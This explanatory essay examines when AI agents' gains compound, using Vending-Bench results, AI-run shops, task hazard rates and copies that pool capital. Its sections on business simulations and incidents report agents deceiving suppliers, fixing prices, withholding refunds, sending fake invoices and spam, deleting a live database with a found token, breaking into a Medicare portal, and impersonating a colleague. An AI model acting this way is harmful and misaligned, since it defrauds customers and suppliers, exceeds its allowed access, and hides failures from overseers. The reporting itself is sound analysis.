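Suppose an agent opens a shop with $100, earns 50% a week on the stock it buys, and can sell at most $400 of stock a week, measured at cost. Each week it buys as much stock as it can afford, up to that limit. For the first four weeks its balance grows by half each week, to $150, $225, $338 and $506. From the fifth week it buys $400 of stock and adds $200 a week, whatever its balance. After 52 weeks it has $10,106. Without the sales limit, it would have had about $143 billion.

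The shop's returns therefore compound as long as cash is the limiting factor, and become additive once demand is. A dollar lost at the start lowers the final balance by $5.06, because the shop would have reinvested it for four weeks, while a dollar lost after week ten lowers the balance by only $1.

| Starting cash | Balance after 52 weeks | Extra balance from doubling the starting cash |
|---|---|---|
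| $50 | $9,770 | $337 |
| $100 | $10,106 | $344 |
| $200 | $10,450 | $350 |
| $400 | $10,800 | $400 |
| $800 | $11,200 | $800 |

Below $400, each doubling of the agent's cash adds roughly the same amount to its final balance, because it brings full sales forward by about 1.7 weeks and each week of full sales earns $200. The final balance therefore rises roughly with the logarithm of starting cash. So at this stage, even an agent that wants only the highest expected final balance should treat risks much as Kelly's rule does. With $100, it should refuse a coin toss that wins $90 or loses $50, although the toss gains $20 on average, but it should accept the same toss after ten weeks, when it has $1,706.

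This agent is cautious because demand is limited. Without that limit, the same toss would raise the expected final balance by 20%, and the agent should accept it from the start.

### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of real and simulated businesses, runs a year-long simulation called Vending-Bench 2. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that each agent gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can, with its final balance as its score. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments.

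The agent carries its cash and stock forward, keeps its profits and bears its own losses. But it has only one machine, and sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week, so extra cash soon stops increasing sales.

The scores below date from 24 September 2026. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other or make deals.

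| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The leading score has risen quickly. In February 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

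A final score does not show whether returns compounded. GPT-6 Astra could have reached $15,515 by growing steadily at 6.8% a week or by adding a fixed $41 a day. The midyear balance would distinguish the two, since it would be about $2,800 with compounding and $8,000 with fixed daily gains.

Under the rules, gains are probably additive for most of the year. If an agent sells its stock for twice what it paid and needs two weeks' supply on the shelves or in transit, it needs about $600 of stock to clear $41 a day after the fee, which is only slightly more than its starting cash.

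A better agent would be short of cash for longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's score. That is $171 a day, which on the same assumptions requires about $2,400 of stock. An agent that doubled its money every two weeks could afford that much stock within six weeks. Its balance would curve upward until then and rise in a nearly straight line afterwards.

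All three models that played both versions made less in Arena, where they shared a location, as one would expect if the number of customers limited profits. But price wars also reduce profits, and Andon Labs ran only four Arena games.

Andon Labs scores each model on Vending-Bench by averaging six separate runs, which also favours expected value over growth. A model that finished one run with $60,000 and went bankrupt with $0 in the other five would average $10,000 and rank above Claude Opus 5.5.

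### Why runs fail

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 can ruin itself by staking too much on one order. Payments are irreversible and some suppliers fail to deliver, so an agent that sends its whole $500 to one supplier may end up with neither cash nor stock. But most recorded failures have other causes.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson's paper on the original simulation, attributes failed runs to misread deliveries, forgotten orders and "meltdown" loops. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced by email that it was closing the business. When the fees continued, it sent an emergency complaint. Smaller orders would not have prevented this failure, because the agent had stopped trading.

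More recent agents can also struggle with logistics. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages a network of machines with a shared warehouse. Stock in the warehouse earns nothing until it reaches a machine, and each restocking visit costs money, so an agent with plenty of cash and customers can still miss sales. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based inventory system.

Coordination is another weak point. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Many went bankrupt, and ordinary coordination failures between agents were enough to make a business lose money.

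### Real shops

In Project Vend, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic told Claudius it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks. A second phase went better, but IntuitionLabs notes that Claudius received a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so the results don't show which change helped.

Another AI-run machine, at the *Wall Street Journal*, started with $1,000. Its agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon ruined, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Buying less would have slowed the losses, but the agent would still have lost money on everything it gave away.

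The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm looks more like a case of oversized stakes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it, according to *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk by Andon Labs' co-founder (Petersson, 2026). The agent over-ordered, spending about $15,000 with suppliers and taking in only about $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. It was also easy to fool. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it.

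Those orders were too large for the café's demand, regardless of its capital. In the shop example, an agent that buys $600 of perishable stock when it can sell only $400 wastes $200, however much money it has. Early sales can mislead an agent about how much it can sell. The café's launch attracted newspaper coverage and unusual demand, and a May headline, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), was much more positive than the later accounts.

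Andon Labs' store in San Francisco has had plenty of cash but few customers. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, its bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. It made 512 sales in that time, fewer than five a day, so more money for stock would probably not have helped much. Its rent stays the same when its balance falls, so these losses add up without compounding.

The company's AI-run radio stations could in principle reinvest their income, for example by buying songs that attract listeners and then advertisers. One station sold an advertising slot for $250. But Petersson says the Claude-run station spends money almost as soon as it arrives and shows little sign of investing for the long term. Spending on songs compounds only if the songs bring in more than they cost.

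Andon Labs signed the lease on the café and absorbed its losses. It kept the café open and replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Results then improved modestly, though Petersson cautions that conditions had also changed. In San Francisco, three Claude models have run the store in succession from the same bank balance. One model's losses therefore leave the next with less money, but the balance isn't final for either model. If the growth argument applies, it applies to the business and its owner, who can also put in more money.

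In Vending-Bench, the final balance is only a score. Nobody spends it, and the next run starts with a new $500.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent that had to pay for its own computing would spend capital whenever it ran, and it would stop working when its money ran out. Most software agents don't face this kind of ruin. The cases described so far are simulated or partial.

The Vending-Bench 2 prompt lists a price of $100 per million output tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and a run uses 60 to 100 million. If the simulation deducted the full price, a year's computing would cost $6,000 to $10,000, and the starting $500 would cover only 18 to 30 days. An agent would then have to earn money within weeks, and the $2 daily fee would be a minor expense.

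Computing for the San Francisco store cost $15,744 between March and June, compared with revenue of $17,194. Petersson's figures don't show whether the store pays that bill. If it does, 92% of its revenue goes to computing, before stock, staff or rent.

In another trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. CodeKK's *AI Daily Digest · 2026-09-08* (2026) reports that they earned nothing and lost about $3,200, including roughly $2,800 spent on computing. Computing therefore cost about $400 per model, more than each had received. If the models had paid for computing out of their $300 and used it at an even rate, they would have run out of money after about 54 hours on average.

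One of the seven, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours. Sleeping is close to the best choice for an agent that pays for its own computing and has no profitable idea. If extra computing earned more than it cost, the agent could spend the profits on more computing, and its returns would compound until it ran out of customers or good ideas. An agent running one vending machine has few opportunities to reinvest this way.

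### Treatment of suppliers, rivals and customers

Once demand limits sales, an agent can't raise its income just by buying more stock. It has to find new customers, charge more, pay suppliers less, or pay out less in refunds. Agents in Vending-Bench have used dishonesty or coercion to do all of these things.

In the September 2026 runs, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. None of the three colluded on prices.

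Earlier models colluded more directly. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Fable also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5 set up a wholesale business without being told to, and TechFeed reports that it offered rivals bulk discounts on condition that they followed its retail pricing. Wholesaling lets an agent get past the limit of a single machine by selling to its competitors, and here it also gave the agent power over them.

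An agent can protect its own balance at customers' expense by withholding refunds. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer $3.50, then considered not sending it because "every dollar counts". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in total across six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty.

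Misconduct wasn't necessary for success, however. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds over the same six runs and still won. GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude and finished ahead of Fable 5 in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Petersson links the lower earnings to Anthropic's removal of training meant to develop business skills, so honesty may not have been the cause.

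The instructions in these simulations stress profit, and some models recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would cheat real people, but real deployments have produced misconduct too. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in fake invoices, and Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job-seekers and sent them spam.

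Financial trouble may make such conduct more likely. Hollbeck and colleagues found that pressure to recover losses changed which tools their agents chose and how often they used them. They also found that the options available for recovering losses were often harmful, such as activities on the dark web. An agent trying to avoid bankruptcy may therefore become more dangerous to other people as its balance falls.

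## Do repeated tool calls and separate tasks compound?

Most AI agents answer customer queries, fix bugs or take on freelance projects rather than trade or run shops. Each task involves a chain of *tool calls*, in which the agent opens a file, runs a command or sends a request to another program. If a task takes 100 such steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and a single failure spoils the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Small risks multiply into a large one here, but that alone does not put the agent in the same position as a gambler who stakes everything on the repeated coin toss.

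The steps' success probabilities multiply within a task, but the agent's capital doesn't multiply across tasks, because the next task pays the same amount whether the last one succeeded or failed. If success pays $100, a task's expected value is $36.60, which already accounts for the risk at all 100 steps. An agent that does one task after another will also average $36.60 a task in the long run. After 1,000 tasks it will have earned about $36,600, with a standard deviation of about $1,500. Expected value and the time average therefore agree, unlike in the coin toss, where the mean grows while the typical run shrinks.

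Earnings become less predictable as the chains get longer. With 1,000 steps, a task succeeds about 0.004% of the time, and the agent needs about 23,000 tasks for its expected earnings to equal their standard deviation. Almost any short queue of such tasks would earn nothing. The agent could easily foresee this from expected value alone, though, because each task is worth less than half a cent on average.

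Expected value is also enough to justify care within a task. Halving the failure rate at each of the 100 steps raises the chance of success from 37% to 61%, which is worth $24 a task. If someone checks the work every ten steps and the agent redoes any block that went wrong, a finished task takes about 111 steps on average, compared with 273 if errors are found only at the end and the agent has to start again each time.

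### Success rates on long tasks

METR, a research organisation, tests agents on software, security and reasoning tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a person. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant *hazard*, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time.

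The time horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. To have a 99% chance of success, an agent has to stick to tasks about 1/70 as long as its horizon. The model predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes, would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated that it would reach that success rate on 15-minute tasks.

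The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might mix people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. For a task of length *t* and a time horizon *T*, the curve can be written as

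probability of success = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The shape parameter *k* equals 1 if the hazard is constant. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls over time, so an agent is less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has survived. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Twelve days later, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value for models at about 0.6.

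The table applies the formula to an agent or person with a horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical model (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The correction makes long tasks look much more worthwhile. Suppose an owner gives this agent ten-hour tasks, and each result needs a $100 check by a person. Under a constant hazard, each success takes about 1,000 checks, or roughly $100,000. With *k* at 0.6, it takes about 16 checks, or $1,600. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on economics of a s i agents* treats this verification cost as the main constraint on agents whose hazard falls.

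Short tasks look worse if the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about nine minutes if its hazard were constant, but only up to about 30 seconds if *k* were 0.6. Neither figure is reliable, because METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that METR's puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher.

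### Does the hazard really fall?

These curves compare different tasks, so they do not directly show what happens during a single task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent succeeds on about 63% of ten-minute tasks. Squaring that gives 39% for twenty-minute tasks, but the actual figure is 47%, because most successes come from easy tasks. The hazard appears to fall with length even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

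Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve like Hamilton's, however precisely METR measures it, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task help to show whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of the same ten-minute task both succeed is 47%, the same as the chance that a single run of a twenty-minute task succeeds. If the hazard fell within tasks, the pair of short runs would succeed less often than the long run, and if it rose, more often.

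Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the main analysis, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five strong models in METR's older data and nine of ten in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people, excluding those with estimated times, the counts dropped to three of five and none of ten. An anonymous conference submission that Zhao discusses independently reached a similar conclusion, calling the falling hazard a "pooling artefact".

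The comparison assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a complete ten-minute task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same 24 steps opened a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. gpt-oss-20b also did worse on the same steps in a longer chain, and the longer lists accounted for about half of the effect.

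The models were small and the arithmetic was far simpler than an agent's usual work, but the result is a reason not to calculate long-task reliability by multiplying success rates from short tasks. There is also support for splitting work up, because Qwen3-8B's error rate fell back to the level of a short chain when Zhao gave it the correct answer to step 24 and presented the rest as a new task.

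Differences in difficulty also affect retries. If an agent fails a ten-hour task because that task is hard for it, a second attempt will probably fail too. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's sets of repeated runs in which 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The owner who pays for 16 checks per success can therefore expect that average across many different tasks, but not from 16 attempts at the same one.

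Steps within a run are not independent either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and stayed hidden for a median of two-thirds of the run, while the agents kept working from a mistaken plan or belief. One error therefore leads to others and affects the outcome of the task, but it doesn't change the size of the next task.

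### A queue of separate tasks

The curve, whatever its true shape, affects a queue of tasks only through each task's chance of success. Suppose an agent can do 1,000 tasks by a fast method or a safe one. The fast method earns $10 with probability 0.95 and loses $50 otherwise, so it earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = $7 a task. The safe method always earns $6.

Over the whole queue, the fast method earns about $7,000, with a standard deviation of 60 × √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about $414. The safe method earns $6,000. The fast method does worse only if at least 67 tasks fail, which happens in about 1% of queues. As the queue gets longer, the fast method's average per task approaches $7, so the riskier method has the higher time average as well as the higher expected value.

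In this case, thinking about the long run makes an agent more willing to take risks. In a queue of ten tasks, the fast method has a 40% chance of at least one failure, which is enough to put it behind the safe method. In a queue of 100, its chance of falling behind drops to 23%. An owner who could not tolerate a bad month might reasonably choose the safe method for a short queue, but that reason weakens as the queue grows.

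The answer changes if the same figures are percentages of the agent's capital. The fast method then increases capital by 10% with probability 0.95 and otherwise halves it, while the safe method increases it by 6% every time. The fast method still has the higher expected return, 7% a round, but its compound growth rate is only about 5.7%. The safe method therefore comes out ahead in the long run, and after 1,000 rounds it is already ahead in about 69% of runs.

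Coding tickets, customer queries and freelance projects usually resemble the queue with fixed payments. Answering 500 queries correctly does not make a support agent's next query any larger. A freelance agent's bank balance may grow, but if clients keep offering projects of the same size, the balance does not affect what the agent can earn or lose on the next one.

### Links between tasks

Tasks that look separate can still affect one another if something carries over from one to the next. The effect depends on what carries over and whether anyone can restore it.

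| What carries over | Ordinary effect | When it compounds | When it is an absorbing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared codebase or database | Later tasks cost more because of earlier mistakes | Each mistake slows all later work by a percentage | Essential data is lost and has no backup |
| Memory | A false note spoils tasks until someone corrects it | Each lesson makes later lessons easier to learn | The agent keeps relying on the note and nobody can correct it |
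| Spent budget | The agent can do less until the next refill | Earnings pay for the next budget | The money runs out and nobody refills it |
| Lost access | The agent misses some tasks | Each success increases later access in proportion | Nobody will restore the access |
| Suspended account | The agent loses work for a while | Better results bring proportionally larger projects | The ban is permanent and covers all its work |

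The delays caused by shortcuts in a codebase can compound. If each shortcut makes all later tickets 1% slower, 100 shortcuts make a typical ticket take 2.7 times as long. If each one instead adds a fixed minute to a 100-minute ticket, the time only doubles. But an agent can recognize a bad shortcut without Kelly's rule by counting all the time involved. For example, it should avoid a shortcut that saves 30 minutes now but adds 36 seconds to each of the next 100 tickets, because that adds an hour of later work.

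The length of a suspension can decide which method is better. In the thousand-task example, if one failure in ten leads the platform to suspend the agent's account and each suspension makes the agent miss 20 tasks, the fast method's expected earnings are still about $6,360, more than the safe method's. If the first suspension is permanent, they drop to about $1,390, less than the safe method's. The payments are additive in both cases, and the drop comes entirely from ruin, because the agent can earn nothing after a permanent suspension.

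### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent running in Cursor deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of a system for trying out changes, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command.

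Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that early messages from Railway suggested it could recover neither the deleted database nor any backups. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and its founder spent a day helping customers piece together their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data two days later.

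The same command could have put a company with no backup and no helpful host into an absorbing state. PocketOS instead faced several days' work, much of which fell on its customers. Railway has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. The agent's returns never compounded, and it had no stake to reduce, so it needed to leave the live database alone.

Smaller losses of the same kind continue. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, which also reported the loss of a year of lecture notes.

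### Resetting the agent and resetting the world

A developer can end an agent's run, clear its memory and restart it from the same position, but this doesn't undo anything the agent changed outside the run. The PocketOS agent could have started its next task with its memory cleared while car rental firms were still reconstructing their bookings.

An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government system in June 2026 shows the difference more clearly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme,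 and found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that the agent had also created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept access. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) lists three other government systems as potentially compromised.

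OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Restarting the agent would have cleared its memory of the portal, but the test file and the security hole would have remained, the non-public data would still have been read, and the government would still have had to investigate.

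A task can therefore be a separate episode for the agent even when its effects on other people last. If the agent is scored only on that task, growth arguments give it no reason to avoid harming other people, even permanently.

Restoring an agent's earlier state may not even be enough to finish the task. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent failed because of a plan or policy that it would have followed again after being restored. They also describe a run in a simulated company in which an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have let it try again, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

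### Reasons for caution in additive work

An owner can make an agent with additive returns more careful, without making it risk-averse, by counting the harm from failures in its objective. In the thousand-task example, the fast method is better as long as a failure costs less than $70. Suppose each failure costs the owner $50 and a customer another $30. Counting both losses, the fast method earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 80 = $5.50 a task, so the safe method is better.

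Making the agent averse to risk on every task is a poor substitute. A sufficiently risk-averse agent will choose the safe method whether or not customers lose anything. If the only loss is the owner's $50, the agent gives up about $1,000 over the queue without protecting anyone.

Penalizing an agent for harm works only if somebody notices the harm before the agent is scored. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to identify the Medicare breach, so a score given at the end of the run would have left the breach out. If an owner detects only one failure in four, the agent's expected penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Quadrupling the penalty corrects this if all failures are equally easy to detect. But if the agent can influence which failures are detected, a larger penalty also gives it a stronger reason to hide them.

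Rules can help where nobody can estimate the harm well. An agent that is forbidden to delete live data doesn't have to estimate the probability that a backup exists. The rule also has to apply wherever the agent can act. When the PocketOS agent ran, Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted data immediately. The agent's token also gave it access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway offered tokens limited to a single project.

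Rules can also prevent legitimate work, because some tasks require an agent to delete things. A human reviewer or a separate program can allow useful actions and stop harmful ones. Suppose a reviewer catches four failures in five before they do any damage, so those tasks neither earn nor lose money. If each failure would cost $80 in all, the review is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 80 = $3.20 a task. If the review costs $1 a task, the fast method earns an average of $7.70 after subtracting that cost and the customers' losses, which is again more than the safe method earns.

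The reviewer has to be able to stop or repair the action, not just comment on it. In 72% of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of all the runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. They also found that independent judges reading the neglected evidence could have caught most of the failures, as could checks of the agents' beliefs against the outside world. These checks have to come before an action such as deleting a database or entering someone else's server, because the damage may be impossible to undo.

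## Does the argument hold when one owner runs many copies?

Peters's case against expected value assumes that an agent has only one run and cannot collect the winnings of luckier runs. *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) describes expected value for a single system as "an average over imagined parallel universes". But a developer can start a thousand copies of an AI agent at once, and all their runs are real. The owner can then collect something close to the average, even though no single copy receives it.

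The right amount of caution depends on whose capital is at stake. A trading copy that goes broke has lost everything it could stake, but its owner may have lost only a thousandth of a portfolio. Customers and bystanders may also have suffered losses that don't appear in either the copy's account or the owner's.

### Copies with separate accounts

Suppose an owner gives 100 to each of 1,000 copies, and each copy stakes all its money on its own coin toss in each of 20 rounds. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%. The median copy ends with about 35, and three copies in four lose money, but the owner's total rises from 100,000 to about 265,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. If every copy had staked the Kelly fraction of 25%, the total would have averaged only 128,000. Even an owner who cares about growth should therefore tell these copies to stake everything.

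This advice fails if the copies play for long enough. Let σ² be the variance of one round's log return. After *t* rounds, the logarithm of a copy's capital has a standard deviation of σ√*t*. Rich copies count for more in the mean, so most of the mean comes from copies whose log capital is around σ√*t* standard deviations above the median. The luckiest of *N* copies is only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above it. The group therefore starts to lack the copies that supply most of the mean when these two numbers are equal, which happens after

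*t* = 2 ln *N* / σ² rounds.

Peters and Adamou (2018) derive the same formula in *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion*, using a model that physicists developed for disordered magnets. For the coin toss, σ² is about 0.21 if a copy stakes everything and about 0.0124 if it stakes 25%.

| Number of copies | Rounds until the average falls behind, staking 100% | Rounds until the average falls behind, staking 25% |
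|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 1,110 |
| 1 million | 132 | 2,220 |
| 1 billion | 197 | 3,330 |

Counting heads gives a similar answer. After 66 rounds of staking everything, runs with at least 47 heads contribute more than half of the mean, but 1,000 copies have only about a 31% chance of including at least one such run.

The average starts to fall below the expected value earlier than the table suggests. In *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, Peters and Klein (2012) simulated groups of up to 1,024 runs with almost the same drift and variance as the coin toss. After 36 time units, the expected value was about 6 times the starting value, and the typical average of about 1,000 runs was already lower by one starting value. An owner who wants the average to be reliably close to the expected value should allow only about half the time in the table.

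Peters and Klein also prove that the average of any finite number of separate runs eventually grows at the same rate as a single run, so in the coin toss it eventually shrinks. After 1,000 rounds, the 1,000 copies have about a 2% chance of holding more in total than they started with, although their expected total has grown by a factor of more than 10²¹.

Adding copies delays this only slightly, because doubling their number adds fewer than seven rounds. The fact that each copy runs only once is therefore a poor reason for caution in a short project, but in a long project even an owner with a billion copies can lose. The owner can do much better by moving money between the copies.

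### Pooling after each round

Two copies start with 100 each. One wins and has 150, while the other loses and has 60. If they pool their money and split it equally, each has 105. If the first copy loses the next round, the second wins, and they pool again, each ends with 110.25. Without pooling, each would have ended with 90.

*An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* generalises this example. When *N* independent copies pool after every round, the variance of each copy's return falls to σ²/*N*. With an expected return of μ, the growth rate is therefore about

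μ − σ²/(2*N*).

Two copies that stake everything on the coin toss lose 0.2% a round. Three gain 1.6% a round and ten gain 4.0%, not far below the 5% growth in expected value.

Pooling also changes how much each copy should stake. A pool of independent copies is equivalent to one agent spreading its money over several tosses. With five or more copies, the pool grows fastest if every copy stakes everything. If each copy instead followed Kelly's rule as if it were alone, even a very large pool would grow by about 1.2% a round instead of 5%.

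A large group of copies doesn't have to pool every round. If 1,000 stake everything and pool every 20 rounds, the total still grows by about 4.9% a round, because 20 rounds is well below the 66 rounds in the table.

Pooling also protects against ruin when returns add rather than compound. In the earlier gambler's ruin example, where each bet wins a unit 55% of the time, a copy with one unit has an 82% chance of going broke. If ten such copies keep separate accounts, about eight will probably go broke. If they share ten units and take turns to bet, they have an 87% chance of never going broke and a 13% chance of all going broke together. Apart from reducing the risk of ruin, pooling doesn't make an additive process grow faster. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) likewise warns that the compounding model has limitations in additive settings or where growth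 opportunities run out.

Pooling may be harder to sustain when copies have different owners. Peters and Adamou note that pooling leaves expected capital unchanged, so a copy that has just won could raise its expected capital by leaving with its winnings. A single owner can move money between copies, but separate owners need a contract that nobody has reason to break. *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance* (Armstrong, 2026) proves that in a very large group, contracts lasting one period at a time can do as well as any long-term contract that members would keep. The proof assumes that members have no shared risks they cannot insure against, which may not hold for copies of one model.

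### When copies win and lose together

Copies that run the same model, read the same news and receive the same instructions may all make the same bet. The correlation ρ between their returns is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always win and lose together. Peters and Adamou show that for a pool of *N* equally correlated copies, the variance is

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*.

As *N* grows, the variance of the pooled return approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so growth cannot exceed about μ − ρσ²/2. At a correlation of 0.25, a million copies reduce the drag only as much as four independent ones would. If copies stake everything on the coin toss, even an unlimited pool stops growing at a correlation of about 0.49 and shrinks at higher correlations.

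Suppose that in some rounds a single toss decides the result for every copy, and in the other rounds each copy has its own toss. The share of rounds with a common toss equals the correlation.

| Correlation | Growth per round, 3 copies | Growth per round, 10 copies | Growth per round, unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.6% | +4.0% | +5.0% |
| 0.1 | +0.9% | +3.1% | +3.9% |
| 0.25 | −0.1% | +1.6% | +2.4% |
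| 0.5 | −1.8% | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| 1 | −5.1% | −5.1% | −5.1% |

Biologists and economists call this the difference between individual and shared risk. The economist Arthur Robson used it in 1996 to explain why evolution might make animals more averse to risks that strike everyone at once. Suppose each plant has an even chance of leaving 1.5 or 0.6 descendants a year on average, whether the risk is individual or shared. If each plant's luck depends on whether an animal finds its seeds, a large population grows by 5% a year. If it depends on the weather, which is the same for all of them, the population shrinks by about 5% a year in the long run.

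A test of a single copy may measure its edge and variance perfectly and still not show whether a thousand copies would be safe. To find that out, the owner has to run several copies and compare their results round by round.

Evidence from the two trading fleets suggests that copies often act alike. In the first fleet, where every vault used the same Qwen model, Barton and colleagues found that 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within one hour on 1 March. They also counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings (the tokens both held, as a share of those either held) rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the run.

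If every vault had split its money equally among the same number of tokens, and the tokens' prices had moved independently, that overlap would imply a correlation between vaults' returns of about 0.47 at the start and 0.64 at the end. The real figure could be lower, because vaults also held uninvested ether and divided their money unevenly, or higher, because memecoins often rise and fall together. Vaults that bought the same token an hour apart may also have paid very different prices, so similar purchases do not prove similar returns.

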